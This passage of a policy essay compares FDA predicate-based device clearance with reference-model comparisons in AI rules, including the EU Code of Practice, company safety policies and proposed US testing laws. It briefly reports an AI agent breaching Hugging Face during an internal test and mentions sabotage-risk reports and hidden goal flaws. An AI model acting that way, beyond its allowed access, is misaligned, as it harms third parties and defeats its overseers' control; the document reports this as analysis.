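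The study of the 691 devices also checked them against the FDA's recall and injury databases in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices (5.8%) a total of 113 times, and 85 of the recalls involved software. The FDA had received 489 reports of adverse events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Of the devices with such reports, 39% had been recalled, compared with 4% of the rest.

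The recall rate is about half the 11.1% that Dhawan and colleagues found for cleared devices in general, but many of the AI devices were newer, and the two studies covered different periods. The rate is also a weak measure of the AI itself, because the list includes whole scanners. One recall was for grease that could leave marks on head images, and another was for scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing. Errors by the AI are harder to count. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the case may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and nobody files a report.

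### Kim's case against treating AI as a device

Kim thinks the FDA went wrong before comparing AI products with existing devices, by classifying AI as a device in the first place. In 1987 the agency issued a draft policy that treated some medical software as devices, and it later treated AI as a kind of software. A year before the draft, Vincent Brannigan, a University of Maryland professor, told a House committee that FDA staff regarded software as "some kind of new bedpan". In Kim's view AI is even less like a physical product than other software is, because a trained model is a set of statistical relationships rather than instructions written by a programmer. He concludes that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning and that the 96% share is a clear sign of failure. He suggests regulating medical AI through the FDA's drug center or creating a new center for it.

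Kim's argument about categories is too weak to support his conclusion, because a reviewer can measure how often a program finds a collapsed lung without deciding whether a statistical model is a "device". He also overstates his point when he describes the 510(k) pathway as designed to eliminate testing for safety and efficacy, since reviewers can ask for performance data when a new device's technology differs from the earlier device's.

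Kim's more telling example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients in the 1980s. He attributes the deaths to software that the manufacturer reused from an earlier device without fully checking that it suited the new one. Comparing parts separately can miss that kind of fault.

Moving AI to the drug center would probably mean stricter evidence requirements before sale. It would not solve the problem of updates, because a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, whereas a model may change.

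### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's main answer to the problem of updates is the predetermined change control plan. In its original filing, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress wrote it into the statute in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorized them. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of 295 AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025 had a plan.

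The protection a plan gives depends on its tests. Suppose a program scores 0.85 on a set of test images, and its maker promises that each new version will score no more than 0.01 below the one it replaces. The maker could keep that promise and still let the score fall to 0.75 after ten updates, which is predicate creep within a single product. A fixed minimum of 0.84 on the same images would prevent this.

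The plan must also require testing on the right patients. The retrained Beth Israel model would have passed a test that used only NIH images, even though it had become much worse for Beth Israel patients.

A change control plan lets a manufacturer make the changes it covers without filing a new notification for each one. The FDA reviews the test for those changes in advance, and the manufacturer runs it later. Changes outside the plan may still need a new notification, and a device that takes the 510(k) route must still be equivalent to an earlier device, its predicate, before it goes on sale.

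### The discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into the comparison because its uses are so open-ended. A program that answers patients' questions in ordinary language might offer a diagnosis in one answer and advice about insulin in another. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a summary for an advisory committee, the FDA said it could struggle to classify a device whose intended use is not well defined. Comparing such a device with a predicate is difficult for the same reason, since that also depends on intended use.

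On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency says on its page for the paper that the document is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal authority.

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA says it has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical. The agency is considering an assessment of competence, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on a cream for poison ivy would rank low, and advice on whether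 chest pain needs emergency care would rank high.

The assessment would have two stages. The first would use laboratory tests, or benchmarks, to measure abilities such as recognizing an emergency, staying within the device's intended scope and admitting uncertainty. The second would check the device in conditions closer to practice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five methods, from running the device on past cases to conducting a prospective study. One is to run the device alongside doctors without showing them its answers.

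For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests judging the device against a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician", which would compare it with good medical practice instead of an earlier product. The FDA is also considering whether independent organizations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Shared tests would let reviewers compare devices directly, without following a chain of predicates.

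This would depart in substance from the comparison test, but the FDA has not proposed changing the test in law. Covington reads the paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence. Competence tests could become the performance data in an ordinary 510(k) filing, which would still need a predicate, or support a De Novo request if no predicate exists.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device through the 510(k) pathway. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any such device, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath. The disagreement may stem from definitions, since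 the FDA counts a device as generative only if the model is integral to its output or function.

The paper's other large idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for closer monitoring after sale, such as repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of its answers. Monitoring could catch problems that no earlier test would reveal, especially when a device relies on another company's general-purpose model and that company changes it. Innolitics, which advises device makers, has argued for this trade since 2024, partly because it would cut manufacturers' costs before they have any revenue.

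The trade depends on effective monitoring, and the FDA's record on monitoring is poor. Kim makes the same objection to the agency's wider shift toward checking devices after sale. Congress has ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, thinks the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes but those for monitoring may need new legal authority. She adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

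## Comparison with earlier models in today's AI rules

The FDA's change control plans and its ideas about competence tests apply only to AI that companies sell as medical devices. Most of the best-known AI models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose models that can write, program and answer questions. Their developers do not need a clearance like the FDA's to release them in the United States or the European Union. Several newer rules still base part of the assessment of a new model on a comparison with an earlier one, the reference model. This comparison mostly determines how much checking the new model gets, whereas in the 510(k) pathway it determines whether a company may sell its device.

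### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their misuse or failure could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025). A day earlier, the European Commission confirmed its approval of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet these duties. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. Penalties became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

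According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must identify its systemic risks, analyze them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It must always consider four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The Code reduces some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or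 safer" than a "safe reference model". The company compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify for the reduced work on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

An earlier model can be the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
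- The company making the comparison knows enough about the earlier model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to match it:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
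- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities linked to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

Suppose a developer fully assesses a large model in January and in March releases a smaller, cheaper one trained to imitate it. The small model scores lower at programming and at finding security flaws, and it has the same filters on dangerous requests, so it could count as similarly safe with respect to cyberattacks. But if the developer also lets the small model run unattended on customers' computers for days, criminals might use it in ways that the January assessment did not cover. It would then fail the comparison even though its scores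 had not changed, much like the heated catheter.

A more powerful medical device can still be equivalent to its predicate, but a model that is clearly more capable than its reference model cannot be "similarly safe" under the Code. Old models therefore stop being useful as references much sooner than old hip implants stopped being useful as predicates. When the Code came out, its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models on the EU market. All three were on sale early enough to serve as references without a full assessment under the Code, but only for models that are no more capable. The concession mainly helps companies that release small versions of their large models.

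### Less outside scrutiny

A similarly safe model still needs a report to the AI Office, and the company must explain there how both models meet the conditions. The company also still has to run its own tests and decide whether the risks are acceptable. Four duties fall away:

- having independent outside experts test the model for that risk
- giving outside researchers free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards
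- sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable (this exemption applies only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified)
- publishing a summary of the report.

All four involve people outside the company looking at the model or at the company's reasoning. Dropping them makes sense if the comparison is right, because outsiders would mostly repeat work done on the reference model, but outsiders are also the most likely to notice if the comparison is wrong. The company picks the reference model, chooses the tests and judges the result, and only the AI Office is sure to see the justification. With a 510(k), an FDA reviewer at least sees the filing and can refuse it before the device goes on sale.

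The reference model has the same problem. The AI Office must have received a report on it, but the Code does not require the office to have agreed with the report. The reference model may also date from before July 2025, in which case it may be one that nobody assessed under the Code. This repeats the weakness of the preamendment devices on a smaller scale. The reference model does not have to still be on sale.

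### If the reference model turns out to be unsafe

The Code handles a predecessor that goes wrong better than the 510(k) pathway does. When Boston Scientific recalled the ProteGen sling in 1999, the slings that relied on it kept their clearances. Under the Code, if a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for the newer model or complete everything it skipped. Six months is a long time in this industry, but the company does have to reassess the newer model.

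Faults found in one model also need to be considered for similar models. The Code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a model's report. Under the glossary, a reference model and a model compared with it count as similar. Everhart's team proposed something similar for devices with recalled predicates.

It is less clear whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can be the reference for the next one. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that qualified as similarly safe has skipped the outside testing, and the Code describes it as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. This suggests that it cannot be a reference, so every comparison would go back to a model that had the whole assessment or was on sale before July 2025. But a company could argue that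 an assessment with permitted exemptions is still complete. Then small increases that each company judged "minor" could add up from model to model. The AI Office could rule this out with a sentence of guidance.

### Models already on the market

Like the 1976 device law, the AI Act had to deal with products already on sale when its rules took effect. Developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. Older systems that generate images, sound, video or text have until 2 December 2026 to meet a rule on marking their output. The 1976 law set no such deadline for old Class III devices.

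A deadline can move, as the one for food additives did, and the EU has already changed Article 111 once. The original version set the cut-off for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, at 2 August 2026. The new version ties it to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply, so any delay to those rules also enlarges the group of older systems.

Under the EU AI Act, older high-risk systems are the most like grandfathered devices. A system on the market before the cut-off is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, and only systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless, by 2030. A company with an old hiring program therefore has a reason to leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make it fairer. But Article 111 protects only the old system itself, so a competitor gains nothing by making a similar program, whereas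 under the 1976 law a device maker could benefit from similarity to a grandfathered device.

The meaning of "significant change" is harder to settle. The Act's introductory text equates it with a "substantial modification", a change that the developer did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Much as under the FDA's change control plans, changes the developer described in advance do not count. However, a system that predates the rules may never have had an initial assessment to check changes against.

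Under the EU AI Act, the compliance deadline for an updated general-purpose model can depend on whether it counts as the same model as the original. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, covers the easy cases. If the original and the modified version both came out before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came out later, neither gets extra time. The answer is less clear for a model released in June 2025 and updated that September. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's further work on a model after its main training run as part of the same model, which suggests that the update shares the extra time. As a rough guide, a different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Because the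 extra time ends in 2027, companies can gain only a limited amount from these distinctions.

### What triggers a new assessment inside a company

Much of this regulation grew out of safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for the laws of California and New York. Under these policies, companies also compare new models with old ones, usually to decide when a new assessment is needed.

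Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. If it decides that the risks of a model it uses only internally significantly exceed those it has analyzed before, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

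This baseline moves because an analysis in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, counts as public. If every card covers the relevant risks, each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of modest improvements might never lead to a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this drift to a few months. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models as a group in these reports and to justify the grouping, which is closer to how the FDA's panels treated device types than to a review of each product.

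Anthropic has used firmer baselines before. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if its training computation, adjusted for better methods, was about four times that of the last model to have one, or if six months of further improvements had built up. At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when it had become hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic (2026) promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A fixed baseline like this cannot drift, but eventually every new model will exceed it and need the report.

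OpenAI relied less on comparison with earlier models in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release and changes that made an earlier safety report no longer applicable, such as letting customers retrain the model. It covered incremental updates and smaller copies only if their abilities rose unexpectedly. Because the company had to notice the rise first, the policy depended on routinely testing updates that looked unimportant. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework provided for regular tests of its most powerful models and for tests of any that might show an exceptional increase over earlier ones.

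A new training method may matter more than a higher test score, just as a new material can matter more than a new size in a medical device. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe before using them in training, and whether it can still monitor models trained with them. This assessment does not depend on comparing capabilities, so it could catch a change that leaves test scores the same.

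Earlier models also serve as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's covered models are very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals that affect their behavior everywhere. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such flaws unlikely. The Institute of Medicine was similarly reassured by the long use of old devices. The argument is reasonable as long as the new models resemble the old ones, but the report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

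### A rival's model as the baseline

A device maker can cite a competitor's product as its predicate. Under the EU Code, AI companies would find this difficult because they rarely know enough about a rival's model. Company policies allow comparisons with rivals' models more readily, but for a different purpose.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Its policy now allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems already pose. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on this argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards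 compare with competitors', how that affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body of outside trustees, must both approve the report.

OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

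The argument holds for a single decision, because a second model that gives the same dangerous instructions as an existing one probably adds little risk. But if several companies reason this way at once, each can point to the others and be right that its own contribution is small, while the total risk stays high. The argument also doesn't require anyone to show that the rival's model is safe, and it is strongest when that model is unsafe. A 510(k) predicate, by contrast, must at least have been lawfully marketed, even if it is no longer on sale. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to report absolute risk as well, so that readers can see when a model is no worse than its rivals but still poses a high risk.

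The EU Code has a similar rule. Its security commitment does not require a signatory to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, because thieves would have little reason to steal such a model. But the rule does not require anyone to have found the downloadable model safe, and each stronger open release exempts more models.

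| Rule | Compared with | What the comparison decides | Can the baseline be a rival's product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A lawfully marketed device | Whether the company may sell the device | Yes |
| EU Code, similarly safe models | A fully assessed model, or one from before July 2025 | How much outside scrutiny the model gets | Only with full information about it |
| EU Code, security | A stronger model that anyone can download | Whether the security duties apply | Yes |
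| Anthropic's policy, separate analysis | All models it has analyzed in public | Whether it publishes an analysis between reports | Not in practice |
| Anthropic's policy, marginal risk | Competitors' models | Part of the case for going ahead | Yes |

### Modified versions in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so developers decide for themselves whether an update needs a new report. Device makers make a similar judgment when they change a cleared product. The FDA tried to tighten that judgment in 2011, but Congress stopped it.

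The California law is stricter in two other ways. A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by adding computation in small amounts. The law also excludes risks from information that the public can get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than an AI model of the same general kind, such as a textbook rather than a competitor's chatbot.

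Large developers in California must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A trigger in that framework, such as "significantly more capable", can therefore gain some legal force even though the company chose the words. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, so a similar question about modified versions will probably arise there.

### Eight steps on a capability index

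Predicate creep could happen much faster with AI models than with devices. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. OpenAI's record-setting models rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The rise took eight steps, which averaged 1.4 points and were never larger than 3.3.

Suppose a rule required a new assessment whenever a model scored more than 5 points (an invented limit) above its reference model. The rule's effect would depend on which model served as the reference.

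| Reference model | Fresh assessments over the eight steps |
|---|---|
| The previous record-setter | None |
| The last model to have a fresh assessment, starting with GPT-5 | One or two |
| Always GPT-5 | Between two and seven |

The figures are ranges because the size of each step is uncertain. Comparing each model only with the one just before it would have allowed a rise of 11.3 points without a new assessment. The other two rules, which have the same limit, would have required one.

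The index measures capability, not risk. A model can get better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone planning an attack, and better safeguards can make a more capable model safer to release. The example shows only how a rule can miss a large change made in small steps. It also overstates the danger under the EU Code, which requires tests specific to each risk and has no allowance as large as 5 points. A developer would have to argue that an increase was within the margin of error or too minor to matter. That might be possible for a 1.4-point step on one general index, but it would be harder if scores on tests of hacking ability had also risen.

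The eight steps took eight months. In Shapiro's sample of device clearances, the median predicate was four and a half years old, and at that pace eight steps would take 36 years. Doctors and registries had years to find the faults in one hip implant before the next relied on it, even if they often missed them. The next AI model may be released before anyone has learned much about the last. But a developer that has kept its old models can test the newest directly against the oldest, as makers of diagnostic software can.

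### When a new model does worse

A comparison can also show that a new model does worse than an earlier one. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in April 2025, includes PersonQA, a test with questions about public figures. The earlier o1 model invented answers 16% of the time, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. However, o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 did (59% against 47%). OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

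The 33% would have been hard to interpret without o1's result, because nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of invented answers to questions like these. Comparing the models doesn't require an agreed rate, and Shapiro makes the same argument about comparing devices. The comparison shows that something got worse, and engineers can then look for the cause.

Ability tests alone would have missed this, since o3 was the stronger model on most of them. The EU Code lists a tendency to make things up among the sources of systemic risk that companies should consider, and its test for similar safety covers differences in tendencies as well as abilities. But the Code came out three months after o3. OpenAI published the card on the day it released both models, and no rule then in force required it to explain the difference to a regulator first.

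## Would a limited testing duty for AI grow into approval?

Governments that test AI models before release mostly cannot block them. A legislature could make this testing compulsory and still let the developer decide whether to release the model. Would such a duty later grow into approval, so that nobody could sell a model until a regulator had found it safe?

The 510(k) pathway began as a reporting duty and became a requirement for permission. For 14 years, a company could sell its device if the FDA did nothing for 90 days, and then Congress ended that rule. But the test is still a comparison with an earlier device. A testing law for AI could develop the same way, with a government gaining the power to block models while its test stays narrow.

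### Who can test a model, and who can stop one

Most US government testing of AI models is done under voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

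On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before they share those models with outside partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It adds that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny.

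Outsiders can't easily check how the program works. The administration finalized its testing framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

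The government has used export controls to restrict AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel because the department had consistently advised that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter.

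In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release either. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its powers to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models and to require developers to restrict or withdraw a model. In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and no statute lets it block a release.

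| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Can the government delay or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US, CAISI agreements | No | No |
| US, June 2026 order | No | No, but developers may agree to wait up to 30 days |
| US, export controls | Yes | Yes, on a contested legal basis |
| US, September 2026 accord | No | No |
| UK, AI Security Institute | No | No |
| EU, AI Act | Yes | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

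### Bills that would go further

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

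A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law and the 1976 device law had the same kind of default. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, the 1938 Act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. The NSA would also have at most 60 days.

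Other proposals would let the government intervene without reviewing every model first. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

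Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would still need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto. Some Republicans support safety rules, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

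### Would the forces behind 510(k) act on AI testing?

The thousands of device filings that arrive every year helped make full approval impractical. Workload would matter less for AI. The EU Code's drafters assumed its safety chapter would cover at most 15 developers. If each released four models a year, and ten reviewers spent a month (170 hours each) on every model, the reviews would take 102,000 hours a year, or about 57 full-time staff. If each developer submitted a new version every month, the regulator would need about 170. By comparison, moving all cleared devices to full approval would have taken about 1,970 extra reviewers at the historical averages.

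The inputs to this estimate are invented, but the gap is so large that even big errors in them wouldn't close it. Skilled staff may be harder to find than the total suggests, since the regulator would compete with developers for them. Gottheimer says outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. A short-staffed regulator could then read the rules generously, as the FDA did, for example by deciding that few updates count as "substantial".

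Funding looks more like the device case. In June 2026 CAISI still had no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, which could pay for several hundred people. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the 1976 device program also had a staffing plan.

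Developers could pay instead, as device makers do. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's fees ensure enough money for reviews but risk giving companies leverage over the agency. With only a few developers paying, that leverage could be greater, since losing one would leave a gap in the budget.

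Precedent would have little force at first, because a government that only tests a model and reports the results gives the developer no clearance to defend and competitors none to cite. If a favorable review became a condition of release, a developer whose last model had passed could argue that a similar new model deserved the same result. Even so, such precedents might lose their value sooner than device clearances, which can stay useful to competitors for decades, because a model may be out of date within a year.

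The export-control letter could lead AI developers to want a statute, as device makers did when the FDA was classifying their products as drugs. On the day the Commerce Department eased its restrictions on Anthropic, another developer said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown. Developers could find a review with published deadlines easier to plan around than a letter that arrives after launch.

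Interest groups would affect AI policy differently than they did device policy. Frontier developers are few and have a great deal at stake, so by Olson's reasoning they should find it easy to act together. But patients seldom knew how a device had reached the market, whereas AI is already a voting issue. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a new group has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills, so the result does not show support for an approval requirement.

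AI companies don't all want the same thing either. Many AI leaders said this fall that governments could help supervise development, but it's unclear how much oversight they would accept. A leading developer might even gain from approval if it could meet the requirements more easily than its rivals. Similarly, companies with approved devices have resisted having those devices moved to a lower class.

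### Where AI models differ from devices

A general-purpose model has no settled intended use to guide reviewers' choice of tests, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could list all its possible harms in advance. Testers therefore look for a few specific dangers, such as hacking or help with weapons. If this testing grew into approval, the approval would probably certify that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities, rather than that it was safe and effective for some purpose.

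Rising capability also makes comparison with an earlier model less useful as an easy route to market. A company selling a new hip implant wants to show that it is much like the old one, whereas an AI developer usually advertises how much better its new model is. Most flagship releases would therefore not qualify for a lighter review like the EU Code's. The risk is that developers or regulators would stretch the rule until those releases qualified, much as the FDA stretched "substantially equivalent".

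The baseline model may also be only a few months old, too recent for slow harms to have appeared in use, so the comparison has to rely on tests. Retesting old models helps only with dangers that testers already know to look for.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it far more easily than a surgeon can remove an implant. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June and could switch them back on later. A regulator's power to act after release is therefore more valuable for these models than for devices. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no regulator can reliably get them back.

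AI models can also do harm before anyone sells them. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal test that used an unreleased model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days later. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it may not apply to the kind of breach that prompted it. Approval modeled on device law would have a similar gap if it were required only when a company wanted to sell a model.

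### Proposals for approval

*Certified Safe* tries to close that gap by starting before training. It bases its scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop and shows that it has agreed safety and security measures in place.
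2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer needs results that satisfy the whole list. The regulator then issues a "deployment card" that states the legal conditions of use, along with duties that continue after release.

Under the scheme, a model must meet requirements written for it, regardless of whether it resembles an earlier one. The report lists several obstacles. Developers might use a model internally without permission. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee safety, or reliable experiments for testing them. A threshold based on computation may cover harmless models, and the process could slow American companies.

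The report is too optimistic about its precedents. It counts medical devices among the successes of approval, although most reviewed devices reach the market through clearance. Aircraft certification also allows comparison with earlier designs. In 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX by amending a certificate first issued in 1967, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Premarket approval similarly uses supplements to review changes to approved devices. An approval system for AI would need some way to handle updates, and that could bring back comparison with earlier models.

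The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell took a more cautious view in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that simply applying this model to frontier AI would work badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many parties share responsibility for a model over its life. They do not rule it out, and think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

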